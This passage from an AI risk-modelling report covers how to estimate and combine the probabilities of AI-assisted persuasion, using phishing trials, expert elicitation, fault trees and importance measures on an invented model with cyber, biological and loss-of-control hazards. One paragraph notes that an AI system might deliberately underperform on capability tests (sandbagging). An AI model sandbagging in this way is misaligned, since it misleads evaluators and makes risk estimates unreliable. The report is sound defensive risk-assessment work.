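(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, which is the share of the 3,310 they sent rather than of those that arrived.)

Whether AI provides any uplift here depends on the baseline. The AI-personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of the generic emails, but less than half that of emails from a human who researched each target. The human sample was only 99 emails, so the human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. But the AI could send personalised emails to all 3,310 people. The team put the cost of doing so at $150, or about 45 cents per click, while a human taking seven minutes per email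 would have needed nearly 390 hours. In a model that separates the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds, most of this uplift belongs under attempts.

The near-tripling probably overstates what personalisation adds. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none, and the two groups may differ in other ways. As a check, the researchers sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Among the half who got the AI-written version, the click rate was between 5.6% and 7.6%, depending on how much information was available. On that comparison, personalisation raised the rate by a factor of about 1.5, though the estimate depends on only about 300 people.

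*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports very different rates from a trial with 101 participants. Emails that AI had personalised without human help and emails written by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, against 12% in the control group. Each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the university trial deserves more weight. Still, the gap between 10% and 54% illustrates how click rates can depend on the people tested and the setting.

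The click rate in the university trial is biased in both directions. A week before the first emails, the university told staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rate. The researchers had their emails exempted from the spam filter, so the rate for a real attacker's emails would be lower. Most importantly, to break in after a click, an attacker still needs the person to type in a password or open a file, and needs the other defences to fail. The trial can inform the step "a member of staff follows the link", but it has little bearing on telephone calls to a help desk and none on the recruitment of an insider.

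Some studies don't even measure clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious the emails looked, because sending them to real targets raised ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) showed participants AI-written emails and asked what they would do. In 36.9% of 1,436 responses, the participant chose to open the link. Such answers may help to rank emails, but a modeller shouldn't enter 36.9% as the probability of a click, because people reading an email for a survey are in a very different position from people clearing an inbox.

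### Expert estimates in SaferAI's cyber models

Because experiments cover so few steps, modellers fill the gaps with expert judgement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's six-step method to nine types of cyberattack. They divided each attack into tactics from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Phishing falls under the Initial Access tactic, which also includes purely technical methods, such as exploiting a flaw in a public website. The team relied on threat intelligence and past cases for the baseline, and one specialist reviewed the values in each model.

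Their models suggest that AI gives more uplift for Initial Access, Execution (running malicious code) and Impact (doing the damage) than for the other eleven tactics, with a lot of variation within each. This is weak evidence about persuasion. Initial Access mixes persuasion with hacking and, more importantly, the team estimated uplift from scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether a system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Neither benchmark includes a person to deceive, so an expert estimating a phishing step had to imagine how persuasive a system with a given hacking score would be.

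This makes some sense, since a system that is better at hacking is often better at writing too. But if a developer trained a system to refuse to write phishing emails, or trained it specially to persuade, its Cybench score might not change, and then neither would the estimated risk. Persuasion may also become useful to attackers at much lower scores than hacking does. Czybik and colleagues beat generic phishing with freely available models that probably wouldn't do well on a hard hacking test.

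For one of the nine models, Murray, Quarks and colleagues got their estimates from nine cybersecurity experts through a modified Delphi process, in which the experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. According to Murray and colleagues' account of the method, each estimate consists of a most likely value and a range around it. The team fit a probability distribution to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every factor and calculates the total risk from those values.

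They simulate each expert's view separately and then pool the results, which preserves disagreement. If five experts put the probability of a phishing step near 2% and four put it near 30%, the pooled distribution has two peaks. A simple average would give about 14%, which matches none of the nine experts' views.

The procedure can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. Experts are well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates as an obstacle to using Bayesian networks. SaferAI's experts varied greatly in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty. Phishing trials provide some check on their estimates, but software security specialists have no special insight into how often a microbiologist could be persuaded to commit mass murder.

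The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. But if AI affects persuasion mainly by multiplying attempts, as the phishing trial suggests, then the number of attempts is the most important estimate and also one of the least reliable.

The team also had language models play the part of experts to produce estimates for more scenarios. The language models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but they gave lower estimates of quantities and showed less uncertainty. The agreement on probabilities is only mildly reassuring, because the humans and the language models may have learned from the same published phishing studies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

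A test of persuasion would be a better indicator for a persuasion step. SaferAI's method allows this, because a modeller can link a step to uplift studies and incident reports as well as to benchmark scores. The click rate in a standard phishing trial, repeated with each new system, would be an obvious candidate.

### How many people the attacker can try

A success rate means little until the modeller knows how many people would do. If any one of n people is enough, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

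P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that AI doubles the success rate from 2% to 4%:

| People the attacker can try | Success at 2% each | Success at 4% each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

With 100 targets, doubling the rate adds only about 13% to the risk, because the attacker would probably have succeeded anyway, but if the attacker needs one particular person, it doubles the risk. At the phishing trial's click rate for generic AI-written emails, 100 recipients would produce at least one click about 98% of the time, so personalisation could hardly make a first click likelier. Personalisation would matter much more to an attacker who had to reach the one employee with access to a certain system.

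For an attacker with 10 targets and a 2% success rate per target, finding 90 more targets raises the probability of at least one success to 0.87, while doubling the success rate raises it only to 0.34.

In the invented model, M = 0.3 is the probability that persuasion works at least once during the period. That could mean a single attempt with a 30% chance of success, or about 18 attempts with a 2% chance each. If AI doubled the chance of success per attempt, M would rise to 0.6 in the first case and to about 0.52 in the second. The difference would be larger with more targets. A modeller who applies one uplift figure to every hazard will probably get some of them wrong, since a cyberattacker can often try a whole workforce, whereas someone planning a biological attack may know of only one suitable person.

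The formula assumes independence, which is often unrealistic for people who work in the same place. Suppose there is an even chance that a company's training makes its staff immune to a trick, and that otherwise each employee falls for it 4% of the time. The average rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success among 100 employees is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, well below the 0.87 in the table.

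Targets can also report the attacker. Suppose the attacker approaches people one at a time, each has a 5% chance of reporting the attempt, and the first report ends the campaign. At a 2% success rate, the attacker has a probability of about 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.29 of succeeding before anyone reports them, however many people remain to be tried. Doubling the success rate raises this to 0.44, an increase of more than half. Persuasiveness therefore matters more when failed attempts are dangerous for the attacker, even if there are plenty of targets.

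### Stating a baseline and a range

A modeller should write down who has to be persuaded to do what, by which means, over what period, and how many people would be enough. They should define the baseline just as carefully, because "without AI" could mean a mass email, a skilled fraudster or no attempt at all. In the university phishing trial, whether AI raises or lowers the click rate depends on which of the first two is the baseline.

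Giving the probabilities with and without AI is better than giving only their ratio, because tripling 0.1% has very different consequences from tripling 30%. The ranges for the two probabilities should also come from the same assumptions. For example, an expert might put the probability of a step at 2% to 20% without AI and 4% to 40% with it, depending on how gullible the staff are. If gullible staff are easier to deceive in both cases, AI doubles the probability across the whole range. A simulation that drew the two values independently could produce anything from a fivefold fall (20% without AI, 4% with it) to a twentyfold rise (2% without AI, 40% with it).

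Modellers should keep the measured and guessed parts of an estimate separate. To estimate the chance of stealing a password, they can start with the two phishing trials, which suggest that 10% to 54% of people click on an email that AI has personalised. Neither trial figure covers how many of those people would then enter a password, so suppose experts estimate that 10% to 50% would. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 1% to 27% per target. This range is too wide, since both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, and a simulation would narrow it. Even so, with the parts separate, the modeller can see that some of the width comes from the lack of an experiment on password entry, which someone could run.

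A model can still be useful when one of its inputs has a wide range. If M in the invented model ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 instead of being exactly 0.3, the probability of the cyberattack would range from 0.055 to 0.08, because the technical route limits how much persuasion matters. The probability of loss of control would range from 0.013 to 0.028. The probability of the biological attack would range from 0.002 to 0.012, a sixfold difference, because that attack cannot happen without persuasion. Better evidence about M would therefore narrow this last estimate most in proportional terms, but that evidence is also hardest to get for the biological attack.

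## Counting a shared capability once

Once every step has a probability, the modeller has to combine the probabilities. Treating each appearance of persuasion as separate can make the total too low if AND gates join the steps, or too high if OR gates do.

### One event, one node

In the invented model, the biological attack needs b (everything except one person's help, probability 0.02) and M (persuasion works, probability 0.3). Suppose that two analysts work on this tree. One adds the event "the insider agrees to help". The other adds "social engineering succeeds" and has the same conversation with the same insider in mind. Their software now finds two events under an AND gate and multiplies both probabilities by b:

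0.02 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0018

The right answer is 0.006, because the insider only has to agree once. In Boolean logic, M AND M is the same as M, so including M twice does not make it less likely.

M OR M is also M, but the same mistake makes the total too high in this case. In the cyberattack, the attacker can get in through persuasion or through a technical route, which works half the time, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. If persuasion appears twice under different names, the software calculates 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.755, and the probability of the attack rises from 0.065 to 0.0755.

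Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn about both errors in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA engineers. To avoid them, they recommend agreeing on a naming scheme before building the tree, since renaming the events in a finished tree is difficult and usually introduces new mistakes. They name a component's failure by the type of component, its identification number and the way it fails. An equivalent name for persuasion could state who persuades whom to do what, and in which period.

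A scheme like this also stops analysts from merging events that are only similar, such as persuading a help desk and persuading a microbiologist. The two events need different names because one can happen without the other. They may still share a cause, which Boolean logic alone can't account for.

### Three steps with a common cause

Suppose a biological attack requires persuading three people: a laboratory employee to hand over a sample, a supplier to skip the usual checks, and a safety officer to accept an excuse for the missing material. The probability that the attackers have a strongly persuasive AI system is 0.3. Each attempt at persuasion succeeds with probability 0.8 if they have the system and 0.1 if they don't. The three outcomes are independent given whether the attackers have the system.

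Averaged over both situations, each step succeeds with probability (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.31. A modeller who treats the steps as independent would multiply the averages:

0.31³ = 0.030

The correct method is to work out the whole chain in each situation and average afterwards:

(0.3 × 0.8³) + (0.7 × 0.1³) = 0.1536 + 0.0007 = 0.154

The first answer is too low by a factor of five. Almost all of the 0.154 comes from the situation in which the attackers have the persuasive system, where they get through all three steps about half the time. Averaging each step first hides this, because 0.31 is not the chance of getting through a step in either situation.

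Now suppose that the three people are alternatives, and any one of them would be enough. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.69³ = 0.67. With the shared cause, the answer is lower:

0.3 × (1 − 0.2³) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.298 + 0.190 = 0.49

Extra routes help less here because they tend to fail together. If the first person sees through an unpersuasive attacker, the other two probably will too.

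Merging the three steps into one event would be the opposite mistake. It would give 0.31 for both the chain and the alternatives, which is twice the correct figure for the chain and about two-thirds of the correct figure for the alternatives.

The error grows with how much the capability matters at each step. If the success rates were 0.4 with the persuasive system and 0.27 without it, the average would still be 0.31, but accounting for the shared cause would raise the chain's probability only from 0.030 to 0.033. The error also grows with the number of steps. With the original rates and five steps instead of three, assuming independence would give a probability about 34 times too low.

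The 0.3 can also represent a modeller's 30% confidence that a single AI system is strongly persuasive, rather than a difference between attackers. The arithmetic is the same, so a modeller's uncertainty about a capability can act as a common cause. This is the usual situation with persuasion, because the experiments leave so much doubt about how well AI would do at the steps that matter.

### How nuclear engineers treat shared systems

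Nuclear engineers face this problem with electricity. A reactor has several safety systems so that one can fail without disaster, but many of them need the same power supply. *Modeling Plant and System Response*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training lecture on risk models, describes a small example. A cooling system has a valve and two pumps, either of which can supply enough water, but the valve and both pumps run on the same power supply.

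Leaving the valve aside, each pump fails if it breaks or if the power goes out, and the system needs both pumps to fail. Boolean logic simplifies this:

(power fails OR pump 1 breaks) AND (power fails OR pump 2 breaks) = power fails OR (pump 1 breaks AND pump 2 breaks)

Suppose that each of the three basic failures has a probability of 1%. If we calculate as if each pump had its own power supply, the chance of losing both is 0.0199², or about one in 2,500. With one shared power supply, it is 0.0101, or about one in 100, because the second pump protects well against a broken pump but not against a power cut.

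The lecture then adds a second cooling system, which has its own pump but depends on the same power and the same valve. Analysts can handle this overlap in two ways. The first is to use linked fault trees, where they draw a tree for each system and give the shared parts identical labels. Software then joins the trees and removes the repetitions. If the first system has worked, for instance, the power and the valve must be working, so the second system can fail only if its own pump breaks. But if one analyst labels the valve S1-VA and another labels it S2-VA, the software will treat it as two valves.

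The alternative is an event tree with boundary conditions. The analyst first asks whether the power is on, then estimates how often each system fails with power and how often it fails without. The three-step calculation above used this approach, with the persuasive AI system in place of the power supply. According to the NRC, most software uses linked fault trees, but the two methods should give the same result from the same assumptions. According to the lecture, neither method makes the analysis easier overall.

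Before doing either, an analyst can draw a dependency matrix, which is a grid with the support systems on one side and the safety systems that need them on the other. The invented model would have this one:

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion works (M) | One of two routes | Required | One of two routes |
| Technical route (t) | One of two routes | | |
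| Other route (s) | | | One of two routes |

Persuasion is the only row in the grid with entries in more than one column. But if the AI system's other route to more access is hacking, then t and s both depend on hacking ability, and the model should include that ability as another shared cause.

Stamatelatos and colleagues advise engineers to draw a tree just deep enough to show dependencies of this sort, and say that trees have more often had too much detail than too little. This gives modellers another test of whether to split a step. They may be able to leave persuasion inside a broader estimate if it affects only one step, but if it affects several, they need to represent it separately so that they can link it to each one.

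Engineers also allow for shared causes that the tree doesn't show, such as a manufacturing flaw in a whole batch of valves. They call the resulting failures "common cause failures". Their term is narrower than "common cause" as used here, because it excludes dependencies that the tree already shows, such as the power supply. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three backup components that each fail one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, they fail together about one time in 100,000, or ten thousand times as often.

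For persuasion, it makes more sense to draw the shared cause explicitly than to borrow this method and assume that some fixed percentage of successes carry over to every other target. *A General Cause Based Methodology* (O'Connor and Mosleh) points out that the popular models of this type apply only to identical components that back each other up, and ignore the particular defences a system has. A laboratory employee, a supplier and a safety officer are not interchangeable like three valves of the same make, and there are no records of how often they fail together, as there are for valves.

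### Common parents and copulas in AI models

In a Bayesian network, the modeller does this by adding a common parent, a node for the shared cause with an arrow to each step it affects. For the three-step chain, the parent is "the attackers have a strongly persuasive system", with a probability of 0.3. Each step then has two probabilities, one if the attackers have such a system and one if they don't.

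If modellers suspect that steps are related but can't say why, they can use a copula. This is a mathematical function that joins several separate probability distributions into one without changing any of them. In a common version, each step has a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and the step succeeds if its score passes a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the step succeeds 31% of the time. The modeller then chooses how closely the scores correlate. For the three-step chain, this gives:

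| Correlation between the hidden scores | Probability that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | about 0.11 |
| 0.7 | about 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.7 gives nearly the same answer as the common parent, and if every pair has the same correlation, the modeller needs only one extra number. But experts have little basis for choosing between 0.5 and 0.7, since nobody observes the hidden scores. A copula also has no node for the cause, so the modeller can't use it to predict what would happen if the attackers lost access to the persuasive system. With a common parent, the modeller can do this by setting the 0.3 to zero, which lowers the chain's probability to 0.001.

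Murray and colleagues describe both methods and recommend copulas when the modeller can't identify the causal relationship. They clearly left copulas out of SaferAI's cyber models, but it is less clear whether they used common parents. In one passage they say they decided against "these more advanced methods" in the cyber example for simplicity, apparently meaning both. In another they say they handle shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, by adding common parents.

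Their method includes three other ways of dealing with dependence. When two routes to the same goal share a step, they calculate that step once and don't combine the two routes' totals. This handles repeated events, as in the pump example. They assume that routes with no shared step are independent.

They also define each probability as conditional on the success of the earlier steps. In principle, this solves the problem for chains without the need for an extra node. In the three-step example, the first person gives in with probability 0.31. If that happens, the attackers probably have the persuasive system, so the second person gives in with probability 0.64. If both give in, the third does with probability 0.78. The product is about 0.154, which is correct.

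However, an expert would have to double their estimate for the supplier on hearing that a laboratory employee had handed over a sample. Experts are unlikely to do this unless someone explains why. An expert who relies on a phishing trial will probably give the average rate for every step, which gives 0.030 again. Anyone using this method should therefore ask experts directly what the earlier successes suggest about the attackers' AI system.

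Each run of their simulation takes all its estimates from one expert. If one expert thinks AI is very persuasive and another thinks it is unpersuasive, a run uses either high values for every persuasion step or low values for every one. But the simulation appears to draw each value separately from that expert's ranges, so it doesn't capture an individual expert's uncertainty in the same way. An expert who is unsure how persuasive AI is would want those values to rise and fall together too.

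### How much dependence to model

Jackson and colleagues write that the usual assumption of independence is "rarely justified". They argue that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for evading detection. The argument seems at least as strong when several steps all rely on persuasion.

But they also give the main argument against modeling every dependence. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Each pair could need its own correlation, and some of those correlations would be so uncertain that including them would defeat the purpose. Some experts at their workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models at all, because the detail might only make guesses look precise.

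This objection has most force against modelling every pair. A common parent needs far fewer numbers. For a chain of ten steps, the requirements are:

| Assumption | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| All steps are independent | 10 |
| One common parent with two states | 21 |
| A separate correlation for each pair | 55 |
| No simplifying assumption | 1,023 |

The 21 numbers are the probability of the parent, plus two success rates for each step. Experts can estimate these rates more easily than correlations, because they only have to imagine an attacker with a persuasive system and one without. But the modeller has to assume that the parent explains all of the dependence between steps, which is false if, for example, two of the people to be persuaded are married to each other.

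A modeller who can't estimate even these numbers can still calculate limits. If success at one step never makes success at another less likely, the probability of the chain is between the product of the steps' probabilities and the probability of the least likely step, or between 0.030 and 0.31 in the example. For alternative routes, the limits are 0.31 and 0.67. Modelling the dependence is worthwhile if the decision would differ between the two limits, and unnecessary otherwise.

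Jackson and colleagues suggest another way around the problem, which is to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might disagree about the total risk but agree about which of several measures would reduce it most. Models that differ about dependence may not agree even on that, however. Suppose that a laboratory could halve the first employee's chance of giving in, whoever the attackers are, or that a government could halve the chance that attackers have a strongly persuasive system, from 0.3 to 0.15. Assuming independence, the laboratory's measure would cut the risk by 50% and the government's by 71%. With the shared cause, both would cut it by about 50%, so a government that assumed independence would overestimate the benefit of its measure and could pay too much for it.

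### Adding up the hazards

Since M is the only link between the invented model's three hazards, an event tree that starts with M gives the exact probability that at least one catastrophe happens:

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion works (0.3) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1533 |
| Persuasion fails (0.7) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0595 |

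The weighted average of the last column is (0.3 × 0.1533) + (0.7 × 0.0595) = 0.0876. Two simpler methods give answers that are very close:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the three probabilities | 0.0900 |
| Combine them as if they were independent | 0.0883 |
| Combine them exactly | 0.0876 |

Adding the risks gives the highest figure because it double-counts cases where two catastrophes happen in the same period. Assuming independence removes only some of this excess, because a shared cause makes catastrophes coincide more often than they would if they were independent. The NRC lecture ranks the equivalent calculations for a single system in the same order.

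The highest and lowest figures differ by less than 3%, which is far smaller than the uncertainty about any of the inputs. If each hazard had its own success rate with a common parent, the hazards would depend on each other less, and the exact answer would probably lie between 0.0876 and 0.0883.

So for rare hazards, allowing for the overlap between them makes little difference to the total. But dependence among the steps of a single chain can change that chain's probability severalfold, as in the example of the three persuaded people. A modeller who has time to deal with only one of these problems should deal with the dependence within chains.

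A shared cause can greatly raise the probability of one hazard even when it has little effect on the total. If the biological attack required the three-step chain instead of M, its probability would be about 0.0006 assuming independence and 0.0031 with the shared cause. The sum for all three hazards would rise by only 3%, from 0.0846 to 0.0871. But if a biological attack would kill far more people than the other two catastrophes, expected deaths could rise by almost the same factor as the probability of the attack.

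The approximation also depends on the hazards being rare. If c, b and l were all five times as large, adding the hazards would give 0.45, assuming independence would give 0.41, and the exact answer would be 0.39. For the same reason, adding the probabilities of the model's five minimal cut sets (c with M, c with t, and so on) gives too high a total: 0.108, which is 23% more than the exact answer. Most of the excess comes from cases where a cyberattacker could have got in by either route. Neither route is rare, so they overlap substantially.

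The sum is the right figure for the expected number of catastrophes in the period, which is 0.0900 however closely the hazards depend on one another. Total expected harm is also unaffected by that dependence if the harms from separate catastrophes simply add up.

However, the harm from two catastrophes might be greater than that. Hospitals would find it harder to treat the victims of an epidemic during a cyberattack on the power grid. The probability of two or more catastrophes in the same period is 0.0023 with the shared cause and 0.0017 assuming independence, so assuming independence understates this risk by about a quarter. The shared cause also affects what people should expect after a first disaster. In this model, a biological attack cannot happen unless persuasion has worked, so after one, the probability of a cyberattack in the same period rises from 0.065 to 0.10, and the probability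 of a loss of control rises from 0.019 to 0.04.

Nuclear regulators have had to consider this too, because several reactors often share a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has extended its safety guide on risk assessment to cover combinations of hazards and the risk from a whole site.

A shared capability also makes the total more uncertain. Suppose the evidence leaves the probability of M equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average is still 0.3, but the expected number of catastrophes is either 0.07 or 0.11. If three teams ran separate simulations and somebody combined the results at random, all three would have drawn the high value only one time in eight, rather than one in two, so the combined results would understate the chance of the worst case. Drawing the value once in each run and using it in all three models avoids this error.

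Murray and colleagues expect this problem to become important as modellers combine more scenarios. In all their estimates, they assume that tests reveal what an AI system can do. If the testers don't try hard enough, or the system deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), every model that uses the results will underestimate the risk. They think the probability of this would matter more than any other parameter. For persuasion, a single test that understated a system's ability could lower the estimates for all three hazards.

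### One event in two categories

So far, this report has assigned each catastrophe to one hazard. In practice, organisations divide AI risks into categories such as "manipulation", "cyber" and "biological", which describe different aspects of an event. Manipulation is a way of influencing people, cyber refers mainly to the systems under attack, and biological refers to the weapon. One event can therefore belong to two categories.

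Suppose a fourth team, responsible for manipulation, models an AI system that deceives a power company employee into giving attackers access. The cyber team has already counted this event as the route that combines c with M, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03. Adding the fourth team's figure to the other three raises the sum from 0.09 to 0.12, although the fourth team has not identified anything new that could go wrong.

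The risk of double counting is greatest when people build a total from an existing list. Jackson and colleagues mention that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, includes many overlapping entries. Someone who gave every entry a probability and added them up would count some events several times. Wisakanto and colleagues' report card is less vulnerable because its headline result is the highest risk level of any scenario. Entering the same phishing attack under two headings doesn't change that maximum, but it could change a sum or an average.

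Modellers who count an event only once can still count its harm twice. Suppose a chatbot campaign persuades many people not to trust their health service, and some of them refuse treatment in a later epidemic. One team puts the cost of the lost trust at £260 million, based on how much the public would pay to avoid it. Another team puts the cost of the extra illness at £200 million. The sum of £460 million is too high if the public would pay £260 million mainly because they fear extra illness, since the first figure then already includes most or all of the second. If it includes all £200 million, the total is £260 million, and the other £60 million is the cost of the lost trust apart from its effects on health. That might cover people's anxiety or the expense of winning back their trust.

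A workable rule is to assign harms according to who suffers what, and to assign each one once:

1. List the end harms in the units that the model uses, such as deaths or money lost.
2. Assign each end harm to the hazard that directly inflicts it.
3. If the direct cause is not one of the model's hazards, work back along the pathway to the nearest one that is.
4. Let other teams keep the pathway in their own models, but have them refer to the harm and leave it out of their totals.
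5. Give an intermediate condition, such as lost trust, a value of its own only for the harm that would remain if none of the listed consequences followed.

If attackers deceive an employee, cut off a city's power and cause deaths, the deaths count under the cyberattack. If someone dies in a biological attack after a chatbot persuaded them to refuse treatment, the death counts under the biological attack. In a natural epidemic, the same death would count under manipulation, because the model doesn't include natural disease as a hazard and manipulation is the nearest cause it does include. Money that a victim transfers to a fraudster also counts under manipulation, because the transfer is itself the loss.

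Other rules would also work if every team used the same one. Teams could assign harms to the earliest hazard on the pathway, but they would often have to argue about where the pathway began. Under any of these rules, the category in which a death is counted is only a bookkeeping convention, so persuasion's share of the risk needs a separate calculation.

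## How much of the risk to attribute to persuasion

In the invented model, persuasion accounts for 32%, 52% or about 20% of the risk, depending on how its share is measured. If persuasion could never work, the probability of at least one catastrophe would fall by 32%. Persuasion opens a route to catastrophe in 52% of the cases where one happens, though another route may also be open. A standard method for dividing the risk among the model's six basic events, so that the shares add up to 100%, gives persuasion about 20%.

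### Importance measures

Reliability engineers use importance measures to judge how much each basic event in a fault tree matters. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines several that need only three numbers. For persuasion, these are the current probability of at least one catastrophe (0.0876), the probability if persuasion were certain to work (0.1533) and the probability if it could never work (0.0595).

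- Birnbaum importance is the difference between the two extremes: 0.1533 − 0.0595 = 0.094. It is also the rate at which total risk changes with the event's probability, so raising M by 10 percentage points would add about 0.94 points to the total.
- Risk achievement worth is the risk if the event were certain, divided by the present risk: 0.1533 ÷ 0.0876 = 1.75.
- Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if the event were impossible: 0.0876 ÷ 0.0595 = 1.47.
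- The removal share is the fraction of the present risk that would disappear if the event were impossible: 1 − (0.0595 ÷ 0.0876) = 32%. Haugen and Rausand call this criticality importance.

The same calculations for all six events give:

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth | Removal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: cyberattack ready except for access | 0.10 | 0.629 | 7.46 | 3.54 | 72% |
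| t: technical route works | 0.50 | 0.069 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 40% |
| M: persuasion works | 0.30 | 0.094 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 32% |
| l: loss of control ready except for access | 0.04 | 0.431 | 5.72 | 1.24 | 20% |
| s: system's other route works | 0.25 | 0.027 | 1.23 | 1.08 | 8% |
| b: biological attack ready except for one person's help | 0.02 | 0.259 | 3.90 | 1.06 | 6% |

The measures rank the events differently. Preventing b would reduce the risk less than preventing any other event, because b rarely happens. But if b became certain, the risk would nearly quadruple. Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how likely the event is now, which Haugen and Rausand suggest may be a weakness.

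*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined risk reduction worth to help engineers choose what to improve, and risk achievement worth to help them choose what to maintain. Persuasion's risk achievement worth of 1.75 indicates how much the risk depends on whatever now limits persuasion's success, such as suspicious staff or an AI system's refusal to write fraudulent messages.

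### Two meanings of Fussell-Vesely importance

Nuclear engineers often quote another measure, Fussell-Vesely importance. According to *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024), some engineers use the name for the removal share, while others use it for the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the total risk.

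In the invented model, at least one of the three cut sets containing M occurs with probability 0.3 × 0.1533 = 0.046. Persuasion's importance on the cut-set definition is therefore 0.046 ÷ 0.0876 = 52%. The extra 20 percentage points come from cases where persuasion worked but a catastrophe would have happened without it, for example because the technical route was also open.

If the software just adds up the cut sets, both definitions give 44%, because the cut sets containing M add up to 0.048 and all five add up to 0.108. But the cut sets overlap, so 44% is wrong under both definitions. Bäckström and colleagues recommend the removal share for setting priorities because it has a clear meaning and software can calculate it exactly.

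The choice of definition can change a decision. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, describes a rule that puts a component in the top category if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, its risk achievement worth exceeds 100, or the two measures exceed 0.005 and 2 respectively. The AI system's other route, s, would miss the top category with its removal share of 0.08, but would qualify under the cut-set definition, which gives it an importance of 0.11.

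Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a related distinction in epidemiology between excess fractions, which count the additional cases that an exposure produces, and etiologic fractions, which count all the cases it causes, including those that would have happened anyway. Suppose investigators examined many cyberattacks like those in the model. They would find that persuasion got attackers in 23% of the time if attackers always tried the technical route first, and 46% of the time if they always tried persuasion first. In both situations, removing persuasion would prevent 23% of attacks. Incident records can therefore overstate how much risk a defence against persuasion would remove.

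### Why removal shares don't add up to 100%

The removal shares in the table add up to about 177% because several events have to happen together. Preventing c would stop every cyberattack, including those in which persuasion provided the access, so an attack that needed both c and M counts in full towards both shares.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain this with component causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. (A minimal cut set is the fault-tree equivalent of a sufficient cause.) They illustrate it with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year:

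| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. If they had not smoked, the rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had not drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both smoking and alcohol. Rothman and Greenland point out that such a sum has no upper limit.

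They also describe a mistake that people could easily repeat with AI. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and argued that much less than 40% was left. Their argument works only if each cancer has a single cause. It would be just as wrong to say that because c accounts for 72% of the risk in the invented model, persuasion can't account for more than 28%.

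When an attacker has alternative routes, the removal shares can understate how much the routes matter together. M and t have removal shares of 32% and 40%, which add up to 72%, but preventing both would remove 89% of the risk, because an attacker who loses only one route can often use the other. If both routes always worked, removing either one would prevent no cyberattacks, and an analyst who examined them separately would conclude that neither mattered. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly warns that a group of components can be significant even if no single member is.

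### Dividing the total with Shapley shares

Sometimes people need shares that add up to 100%, for instance to chart where a total comes from. The usual approach is to introduce the factors one at a time and record how much each adds, but the result depends on the order. In the cancer example, a person who neither smokes nor drinks has a rate of 1. If smoking comes first, it adds 3 and alcohol then adds 8. If alcohol comes first, it adds 2 and smoking then adds 9.

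The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Smoking gets (3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6 and alcohol gets (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5, which add up to the whole increase from 1 to 12.

The cyberattack in the invented model has three factors and therefore six orders. All three start as impossible, and each has its usual probability once introduced:

| Order | c adds | M adds | t adds |
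|---|---|---|---|
| c, M, t | 0 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| c, t, M | 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| M, c, t | 0.030 | 0 | 0.035 |
| M, t, c | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |
| t, c, M | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0 |
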